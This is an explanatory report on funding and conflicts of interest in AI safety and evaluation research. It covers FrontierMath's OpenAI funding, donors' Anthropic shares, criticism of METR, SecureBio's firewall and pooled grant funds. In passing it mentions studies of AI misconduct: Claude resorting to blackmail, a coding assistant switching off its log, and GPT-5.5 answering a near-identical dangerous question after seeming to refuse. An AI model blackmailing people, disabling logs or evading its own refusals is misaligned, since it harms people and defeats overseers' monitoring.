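The following month, a contractor for Epoch who posts as Meemi on the forum LessWrong objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Meemi wrote that many contributors had not known who was paying, and that most people had assumed only Epoch would see the problems. According to AINews, Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of the mathematicians had told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's access.

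Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised under the post. He said OpenAI's contract had barred Epoch from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the problems until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, and it never named the lab. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

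He also mentioned a "holdout set" that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch check the company's scores. By January 19, 2025, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had pointed out that this set didn't exist yet, as the forum user bruce recorded at the time. According to The Decoder, Glazer believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but told readers that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

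Besiroglu apologised again on January 24, and Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

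This account was less favourable to Epoch than the first apology. The contract barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI without permission, but it had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch could therefore have told every mathematician this before they started work.

Some commenters on LessWrong asked what harm OpenAI's access did, since the company had plenty of other hard problems to train on. Others replied that a good test is scarcer than training data. A lab that holds the answers can test many versions of a model and keep the best one, without training on the problems. Suppose 20 versions would each solve 20% of such problems on average. If a lab tested them all on 300 problems, luck alone would put the best at about 24%. Luck on that scale couldn't explain a jump from 2% to 25%, but a lab could also use the scores to decide how to train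 its next model. Some contributors had joined to help measure dangerous progress and didn't want to speed it up.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access when training o3, but had received no answer by January 21. Epoch later measured a score of about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. The gap between that score and OpenAI's December result isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different model and Epoch had changed the set of problems. The holdout set has only 50 problems, so a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Epoch could use the set to detect a large drop in the score, but not a small unfair advantage.

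The December acknowledgement disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark but omitted the most important facts, that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers. It also came too late for the mathematicians to consider when deciding whether to take part.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they begin. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with exact amounts. It also names companies Epoch has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, it lists the original benchmark and two further FrontierMath projects in 2026. It gives no amounts for company work and may omit projects under $30,000, so readers can't calculate how much of Epoch's income comes from labs. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, a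 conflict of interest that wouldn't appear in a list of grants.

### What a reader can do with a disclosure

Even complete disclosure leaves the reader with a difficult calculation. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a new safeguard works, and she knows how often independent and sponsored studies get the answer right:

| | Independent study | Sponsored study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a favourable result if the safeguard works | 80% | 90% |
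| Chance of a favourable result if it doesn't | 20% | 40% |
| Her belief that it works after a favourable result | 80% | 69% |
| Her belief that it works after an unfavourable result | 20% | 14% |

After a favourable sponsored study, she should be 69% confident. Ignoring the funding would make her too confident, at 80%, and dismissing the study would keep her at 50%, which is too sceptical. An unfavourable result should move her more if the study was sponsored, because a sponsored study is less likely to produce one by mistake. By this reasoning, the Anthropic fellows' finding that Claude resorted to blackmail deserves more trust than the same finding from a rival, provided Anthropic would have preferred a different answer.

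A reader can learn from a funding statement whether a study was sponsored. To judge how much that matters, she also needs to know how often sponsored and independent studies reach favourable results, and nobody has measured this for AI safety. Medical reviewers have estimated how much more often sponsored drug studies favour the sponsor, but she can't simply apply their figures to a test of a coding assistant.

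Disclosure may also change how the person making it behaves. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Researchers writing for reviewers and rivals have less freedom to exaggerate than these advisers did. In later experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work best on people who can turn down the funding, which a fellow who needs a lab's stipend to do the research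 at all can't easily do.

A vague disclosure can make readers suspicious without showing them which authors have conflicts of interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of the article's seventeen authors had unstated company ties. They included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of AI and data companies such as Databricks and Together.ai, all of which regulation might affect. In October 2024 a note was added to the article saying that "several authors" had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. The note didn't name the authors or the companies, so a policymaker could only discount all seventeen authors equally, including the twelve whom *Pitfalls*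 doesn't accuse of anything.

Many AI researchers would have recognised the five and known where they worked, but the article was for policymakers, who were much less likely to know. Its argument may still be right, since a company founder can have good reasons for wanting strong evidence.

### Critics have interests too

More than 150 philosophers have signed an open letter asking journals to require authors to disclose ties to AI companies. The essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* supports the request but objects to its focus on industry. It argues that philosophers find it easier to publish criticism of AI than praise, and that they win grants by identifying ethical problems. They also have personal reasons to dislike AI, it argues, because AI makes teaching harder and may lower academics' status. Foundations can influence research too, and the essay criticises the Mellon Foundation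 for steering humanities scholars towards social justice. Its author discloses a grant from a research consortium and the John Templeton Foundation.

AI safety researchers also have an interest in finding that AI is dangerous. An organisation that exists to reduce the risks of AI would struggle to raise money if it concluded that the risks were small, and a researcher becomes better known for discovering a dangerous behaviour than for failing to find one. Readers seem to make little allowance for this. When Barrios and colleagues told people that a finding suited the author's academic reputation, economists' trust fell by only 5%, and the public's didn't fall at all.

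Some of that leniency is reasonable. Academics compete with one another, so one researcher's exaggeration gives another a chance to publish a correction, and universities don't usually have the right to approve papers. But competition corrects less exaggeration if everyone in a field gains from the same kind of result. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* acknowledges that a large number of critical papers doesn't prove bias, because the right number depends on how harmful AI really is. It is sensible for critics to disclose their funding and positions too, but that doesn't mean a lab has no more at stake than anyone else in a paper about its own product.

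### Distrust that goes too far

Readers can mistakenly distrust sound research as well as trust biased research. ANU Reporter (2024), a university magazine, warned about the loss of trust in science and described new research in which learning about scientists' financial motives made Americans trust science less. As an example of the problem, it said an investigation suggested that Meta had altered Facebook's algorithm to manipulate the 2020 election studies. The critics in *Science* had shown that Meta's emergency changes overlapped with one of the experiments, but not that Meta made them to influence the research. The article therefore gave readers a reason for more distrust than the evidence supported.

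Young researchers may suffer most from this suspicion. *Industry collaboration*, a 2025 commentary on health research, warns that people who accept company money early in their careers may have to keep defending the independence of their results. A former lab fellow could face the same doubts about a later paper that no lab paid for, and she could not easily prove that the fellowship hadn't influenced her.

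The fellow could make her work easier to check. Kesselheim's team studied disclosure, but thought it more important for researchers to publish their plans and data, report all their results and have someone independent review the outcomes. If the fellow released her 400 sessions with the coding assistant, a sceptical reader could count how often the assistant switched off the log. If the model were unreleased, she would first need the lab's permission to publish the sessions.

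## Is money from foundations and individual donors independent of the labs?

Money from foundations and individual donors is not always independent of the labs. Several donors behind AI safety research own part of a lab, and some of their advisers have worked for one or married someone from one. An evaluator who refuses all payment from Anthropic can therefore still be funded by people whose wealth rises with Anthropic's value.

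### What the donors own

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly recommends grants. Much of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 forum post.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026) relays Forbes's reporting on that investment. The couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes valued the shares at $500 million that November and later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments into general categories,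 so outsiders can't check the size of the stake.

Moskovitz confirmed that the Anthropic shares exist and said they are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". That answers the suspicion that he profits from favourable safety reviews. But the foundation has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so its grantees may benefit even though he doesn't.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a blog investigation, found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

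The investigation is useful for tracing ties, but its dollar figures are unreliable. It says Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, then later gives the same figure for the funder's grants to all causes since 2011. Neither can be right, because Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 alone.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives directly and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to safety organisations. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and observes its board meetings. Tallinn has said that AI would have arrived about as quickly without his investments, but even if true, this doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

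The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to a lab. Its endowment is a roughly one-quarter stake in OpenAI, and the two organisations have almost the same board.

| Donor or adviser | Tie to a lab | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good Ventures | Anthropic shares | The exact size of the stake |
| Coefficient Giving | Advises Good Ventures; a co-founder works at Anthropic | Whether personal ties affect any grant |
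| Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic | How much he still owns |
| OpenAI Foundation | About a quarter of OpenAI, and almost the same board | How board members handle their two roles |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Shares, and usually a salary | Which organisations they will fund |

### The dispute over METR

These ties became a public issue in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

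Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack author, posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that METR depends on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares because those shares support the organisations that fund it. He also accused the same donors of paying for alarming journalism about AI that creates demand for METR's services. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote. The post soon had nearly 5 million views. Protos, which reported on it, said it had not checked the claims.

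Other critics looked at personal ties. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* (2026). *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported on September 18 that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano ran. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

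METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Neither response addresses Bass's argument that donors' shares create an indirect incentive.

METR's rules are stricter than usual for evaluators, which often charge companies for testing their models. METR uses free tokens (units of model use) from the labs, but says it has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company. It also refuses gifts that frontier lab employees make or direct. This last rule appears to be a change, because METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, though not from senior decision-makers, if these gifts made up less than half of its funding.

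METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, but didn't say how much each donor had promised. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that works through the conference organiser TED, raised about $38 million for METR and RAND that year, including about $17 million for METR.

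METR names many other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people at the trading firm Jane Street. The list, which is incomplete, doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. It does include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which could be passing on money from other donors, and grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. METR's best-documented link to an Anthropic investor is therefore through Tallinn.

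| Bass's claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirms this |
| They are worth over $7.7 billion and make up most of its portfolio | $7.7 billion is the upper limit of Forbes's estimate, and the shares may be somewhat less than half |
| METR's funders depend on them | Unproven |
| The Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism, depends on the same money | Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but Tarbell says donors don't control its reporting |
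| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR gets free model use but no money |

The "somewhat less than half" is a rough calculation. If the $10.1 billion in Good Ventures' filing included its Anthropic shares at $500 million, and nothing else has changed in value, the foundation would now have $17.3 billion, of which $7.7 billion, or about 45%, would be in those shares.

Even if Bass is right about where METR's money comes from, METR has little incentive to protect Anthropic's share price in any single report. Suppose an evaluator gets 20% of its budget from a foundation that has 45% of its assets in Anthropic and gives away a fixed fraction of its assets. A report that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the evaluator 0.09% of its budget, or about $63,000 out of $70 million. If Anthropic collapsed, the evaluator would lose 9%. But it would lose the full 20% if the report annoyed the foundation's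 staff and they stopped funding it, so the opinion of a few grantmakers matters far more to it than the share price.

Bass's theory is also hard to test. He argues that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic, but also that alarming claims about AI help the company by creating hype and a demand for regulation, so a reassuring report and a frightening one would both fit. A more useful test is whether METR says that Anthropic has failed to meet its own standards. METR has criticised the evidence in the company's risk reports, and Ajeya Cotra went further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a comment in which she said she thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Bass could call this hype as well, but it gives regulators and rivals a specific reason to doubt the company's safeguards.

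### Could METR act like an auditor?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a more careful criticism that doesn't depend on tracing money. Gyges answers no because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

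METR has not claimed to be an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. Gyges's argument is therefore stronger against Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than against METR's research. A supervisor can use legal powers against a bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts on them. Publication still has value, especially now that Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports.

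The two other criticisms are harder to answer. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026) reports Barnes as saying that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising, so more money wouldn't quickly solve the staffing problem. The shortage also makes it harder to keep people with personal ties off an assessment, because METR has few others who could replace them. Anthropic could still withdraw voluntary access, whoever METR's donors are.

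### Independence and the wider network

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to most of the field. It responds to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asked frontier labs to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman mapped the ties between labs, donors and Forum members and concluded that many of the members don't meet that description.

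He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support the evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, for example, runs a Forum member called Guidelight. He previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a forecasting institute with funding from the same circle of donors.

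Bak-Coleman judges this pattern using a test from METR's conflict policy. METR asks its staff to list any conflicts among the people working on a risk assessment and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if the list were published. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator was "Cleaner Futures". He expects replies about donors who moved their shares into charities and employees who sold theirs, but thinks the public has to be able to trust the whole structure, whatever the individuals intend.

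The oil comparison fits the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in the company, better than it fits Good Ventures. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety research years before Anthropic existed. A donor who was worried about AI before buying shares in a lab has mixed interests, but his concern didn't start as a way to protect those shares.

A map of ties also doesn't show how unusual they are or whether they affected any findings. Many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked at a lab or have friends there, so a map of METR's critics within the field might look much the same. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to make the map and says it isn't exhaustive. His earlier work with colleagues on social media papers is stronger evidence of how common ties are, because it counted ties in a defined sample.

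A group's results can help show whether it is independent, but they rarely settle the question. SaferAI, which scores companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It has ranked Anthropic first, which critics could call favouritism, but it has also lowered the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which defenders could call proof of independence. We can't tell who is right without knowing what score Anthropic deserved.

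Bak-Coleman's argument about legitimacy is stronger. He applies to donors a test that METR wrote for staff conflicts on a particular assessment, but readers have reason to care about both. If evaluators are going to have a public role, people who don't share the donors' outlook also need to accept the evaluators' findings. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already consider existing evaluators too close to the top labs. However, public perception can't be the only standard, because a viral post with a false claim about a payroll can damage trust as much as a real conflict. METR could help reasonable readers judge for themselves by publishing how much each large donor gives.

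### SecureBio and the OpenAI Foundation

SecureBio's situation is easier to examine because it has openly discussed its tie to OpenAI. The nonprofit has two divisions. One, Detection, looks for signs of new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs, and the other tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave Detection $17.2 million. The division that tests models might therefore be tempted to judge OpenAI's leniently to protect its colleagues' next grant.

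SecureBio gave the divisions separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and published a conflict of interest policy for the AI side. The grant gives neither OpenAI nor the Foundation any formal control over what SecureBio's staff say about models. The Foundation also wanted to check that the organisation's safeguards were strong enough.

An early test came in April, when the AI division was evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The grant was still undecided, and the division's leaders knew about the negotiations. Their team found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then answered a closely related one, from which a user could easily work out the answer to the original. SecureBio published this finding, and the Foundation still approved the grant.

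That is good evidence that the pending grant didn't silence the evaluators. It can't show whether they softened their wording, and SecureBio itself worries about that kind of gradual drift rather than open pressure. The separation also has limits, since people in both divisions want the organisation to survive.

OpenAI itself paid for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, which is a more direct conflict than the grant because no internal division separates that payment from the evaluators. SecureBio also receives donations from Anthropic employees while it evaluates Anthropic's models.

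SecureBio also worries that OpenAI could point to the Foundation's grant as proof that it takes biological risks seriously, and so face less pressure to make costly improvements to its models. This could happen even if every evaluation were fair.

### When one funder dominates

Even if Good Ventures sold all its Anthropic shares, the field would still depend heavily on one group of grantmakers, and what they find interesting would still affect which questions researchers study.

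Epoch AI shows how strong this dependence can be. It lists about $50.1 million in larger donations since 2022, excluding one of undisclosed size. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of that, or 96%. More than half of the rest came from Tallinn or the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Concentrated funding makes it harder for unusual ideas to get money. Suppose each of five funders has a 20% chance of funding a strange but promising proposal. If they judge it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 67%. If there is only one funder, or if all five follow the same adviser, the chance is 20%. The total money could be the same in each case, but different projects would be funded.

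*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million request from the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation. He described the experience as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He is a disappointed applicant, and the grantmakers may have been right, since frontier labs had begun to offer similar tools themselves. But he had few other funders to ask.

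Coefficient Giving also helps create organisations. In a May 2026 job advertisement, it described identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, and said that one new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. This is a good way to start neglected work, but it also means that the same funder may identify a problem, choose who works on it and decide whether the work succeeded.

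Relying on one funder can make an organisation's income very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings in which Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop doesn't prove that a funder withdrew, because a nonprofit may record a multi-year grant in a single year, and Coefficient Giving has since recommended large grants to Redwood. Still, researchers whose organisation depends on one funder renewing its grant every few years have good reason to keep that funder interested.

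Coefficient Giving seems to want other funders to share its role, and has published a post called *AI safety and security need more funders*. New funders will help only if they judge proposals differently. Even a $10.9 million AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation had Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, as a partner. A government-run fund could give researchers more choice of funder, but less so if it relies on the same experts to assess proposals.

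### Will gifts from Anthropic's staff soften criticism?

The largest new source of money may be people at Anthropic. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Projecting from reported shareholdings, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates the pledge at $37.8 billion, around 20 times what Manifund expects the thirteen funders in its table to give in 2026. The founders haven't said who will receive the money, and much of it may go to causes other than AI.

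Anthropic has also contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). If that means 5% of all its shares, the stock would be worth about $48 billion at the May valuation. The fund could become Anthropic's equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation, but it's unclear whether it will support safety research.

Critics predict that this wealth will weaken oversight of Anthropic through another selection effect, without anyone asking for favours. They expect employees to give to organisations whose work makes sense to them, such as those that test models or improve safeguards. Groups that want governments to stop or restrict the company would receive less, and researchers who need funding would notice.

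The prediction is plausible for the field as a whole. People rarely donate to groups that want to shut down their employer, and colleagues tend to hear the same arguments and follow the same advice about giving. But Anthropic's employees don't all agree, and some may fund the company's critics because they have seen its problems from inside.

The argument is less convincing as a prediction about what a particular evaluator will write. An organisation with many small donors loses little if it offends one of them, whereas one with a single large donor could lose most of its budget. METR has avoided the problem by refusing gifts from current lab employees, and the $71 million it has raised suggests that a prominent evaluator can do this and still raise plenty of money. Smaller organisations may find it harder to refuse such gifts.

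Critics have proposed checking whether, over the next five years, groups that call for binding limits on AI development grow more slowly than the rest of the field. Slower growth would be consistent with their theory but could have other causes. For example, a reply to Barnes's post notes that various grantmakers fund only or mainly US 501(c)(3) charities, which puts some advocacy groups at a disadvantage whatever their views on Anthropic.

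A better test would compare each evaluator's reports from before and after Anthropic employees began donating to it. Researchers could ask reviewers who don't know the funding history to rate how critical the reports are of Anthropic and of other labs. If reports on Anthropic became milder after the gifts while reports on OpenAI and Google didn't, and Anthropic's models hadn't become safer relative to theirs, the donations would be a likely cause. Evaluators that refuse such gifts, as METR does, could serve as a comparison group.

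## Which arrangements keep a sponsor at a distance?

A firewall is a rule that keeps a funder out of decisions on grantees, methods or publication. SecureBio built one between its two divisions. A pooled fund is meant to put one between donors and researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute has published enough of its Alignment Project's rules for outsiders to check how well such a fund does this.

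### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

The institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) was nearly half of the new money.

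The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes grants that are mostly between £50,000 and £1 million. It also describes other support, including computing from Amazon Web Services, advice from alignment researchers, and venture capital for ideas that could become products. A grantee might therefore get money from a government and computing from a company.

The selection had five steps:

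1. Applicants sent a short outline by September 10, 2025, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget. More than 800 applied, from 42 countries.
2. Reviewers scored the outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101.
3. The institute gave each shortlisted applicant a "Research Sponsor", who spent about four weeks helping to improve the proposal.
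4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Research Sponsors could not sit on the panel, so nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write.
5. Sixty projects won funding, about 7% of those that applied.

The institute planned to announce the shortlist only a week after the deadline, so reviewers had little time to consider unfamiliar ideas. They also had to favour work that fitted the institute's priorities. The guidance on "practical use" asked applicants to consider how their research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs". Even a panel with no company staff can pass on some of industry's preferences by applying such a criterion.

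The funded projects differ from a typical lab agenda, however. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes grants to economists who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and to Stanford researchers who want to make training more predictable. Another grant went to LawZero for an AI system meant to be safe by design. Safety by design is one of the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. Lab money can therefore support neglected research when a lab doesn't choose the projects.

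### Did OpenAI's money affect the choice?

OpenAI says its grant only increased the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could support and did not influence the selection process. The timing supports this, since the institute had planned to decide by November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution. At the average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's money would cover about 12 of the 60 projects.

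But the rules still leave room for a sponsor to choose projects. Under the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Suppose the experts approve 70 projects and the other backers pay for the best 48. OpenAI would decide which of the 22 remaining approved projects go ahead if it picked 12 of them itself, but not if it paid for the next 12 on the experts' list.

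Nothing suggests that OpenAI exercised this right. The institute could settle the question by publishing which backer paid for each project and whether any backer did its own scoring.

Some of the fund's seven expert advisers also have ties to labs or grantees. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, which isn't a backer. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, but the UK AI Security Institute and the government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, list only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. Yoshua Bengio advises the fund and founded LawZero, which won a grant.

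The advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, according to its website. They may not score proposals, and the institute may well have kept Bengio away from LawZero's application. But the institute mentions no recusals in its public account of the awards, and it could easily have disclosed Kolter's OpenAI role.

### What grantees sign

DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* covers only the projects the department pays for. Other funders may set their own terms, and the terms for OpenAI-funded grants do not appear to be public.

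The department's terms protect publication fairly well. They give the department no right to approve papers, and they let grantees spend the money on publishing results. Grantees own their work, though the department gets a free licence to use it. The definition of confidential information is broad enough to include anything developed during the project, but grantees only have to keep secret what belongs to the department, which probably excludes their own results.

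Grantees have much less protection from the department itself. It reviews each grant monthly and pays in arrears, and either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice. The department can change a project's scope after giving reasonable notice, but the grantee "may not make any changes" to the funded activities. The fellow who noticed the missing logs while measuring instruction-following would need the department's agreement to investigate them.

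The department can also stop payments and reclaim a grant if an employee of the grantee brings it "into disrepute". An official could try to use this clause against a researcher who criticised the government's AI policy, although there is no sign that anyone has. The published example still contains a drafting query about whether part of the agreement needs changing, so signed versions may differ.

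### How the AI Safety Fund lost its outside administrator

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started with a similar separation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two US foundations. The Meridian Institute administered the money, with help from a committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. The Forum said at launch that the fund would mainly support new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. Later calls covered biological risks, cybersecurity and AI agents.

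When Meridian closed, the Forum, the contributors' own industry body, took over the fund and now sets its topics. This may not have changed a single grant, and no company had to break a rule for it to happen. The contributors' distance from the fund depended on one small organisation staying open, and the fund seems to have had no replacement ready. A fund could avoid this by naming a second outside administrator in its founding agreement.

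### Car makers and a cigarette company

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers set up the Health Effects Institute to study the effects of vehicle emissions. Each side pays about half of the institute's core budget. A committee of outside scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results, and the institute publishes that committee's commentary alongside them.

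A Harvard study of six US cities linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and in the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency used it to justify stricter limits. Industry groups disputed the finding and wanted the data, which included confidential health records. The Health Effects Institute, which vehicle makers helped to fund, arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original result, which strengthened the case for rules that many companies opposed.

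The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World started in 2017 with a pledge from the tobacco company Philip Morris International of about $80 million a year for 12 years. It had its own board and said it was independent. The World Health Organization refused to work with it and urged governments to do the same. Researchers at the University of Bath later found from its 2018 tax return that it had spent more on communications than on research grants. It promoted alternatives to cigarettes, and Philip Morris was selling such alternatives. The company ended its funding in 2023, before the 12 years were up. The foundation has since changed its name and says it no longer takes tobacco money.

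| | Who pays | Who chooses projects | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health Effects Institute | A regulator and the industry, about half each | Outside scientists | Needs a government willing to pay half |
| Smoke-Free World | One company, until 2023 | The foundation | Depended on a company with a product to sell |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | A government-run panel | Backers may apply their own criteria |
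| AI Safety Fund | Four labs and some donors | Meridian at first, then the Forum | Lost its outside administrator |

The most important difference between the Health Effects Institute and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World is probably that the institute's two funders, the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, want different things. Each would object if the institute favoured the other, and each needs the other to find the institute credible. The foundation's board could be formally independent and still know that one company provided all its funding.

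Design explains only part of the difference in reputation. Tobacco companies had spent decades using research to mislead the public, so many health researchers would have rejected their money under any rules.

An AI version of the Health Effects Institute would need labs and a body with power over them as equal funders. The Alignment Project only partly fits because, although its backers are mixed, the British government also wants people to use more AI. In the press release, the government's AI minister called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". The government therefore has a reason to want people to believe AI is safe, as well as to want it to be safe.

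### Rules that researchers can set

Researchers and their institutions can also set conditions themselves, whoever pays. Each one protects only part of their independence.

| Rule | What it protects | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractual right to publish | Publication | Some sponsors will refuse, or share less | Cases of harm without it, and greater trust from readers |
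| Researcher chooses the topic | Topic | Less help from the sponsor's experts | Some, from biology |
| Several years' money in advance | Next year's pay | The funder can't easily stop a failing project | Some, from biology |
| Recusal | Choice of grantees, and methods | Fewer qualified people | Little |
| Pre-registration | Methods | Time and flexibility | Good, from medicine |
| Cap on one funder's share | Next year's pay | Possibly most of the budget | Little |
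| Editorial conditions | Publication | Lost contracts | Mixed |
| Refusing company money | Next year's pay | Lost income, and no help with access | Weak |

Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of a thyroid drug worked just as well as the leading brand, whose maker had sponsored her study. Her contract required the sponsor's written consent to publish, and she withdrew the paper in 1995, shortly before it was due to appear. It came out only in 1997. Thinking Machines Lab's approval rule would give the company similar power over the publication of most work done under its grants. A contract that gave the company only a fixed period for review would avoid this.

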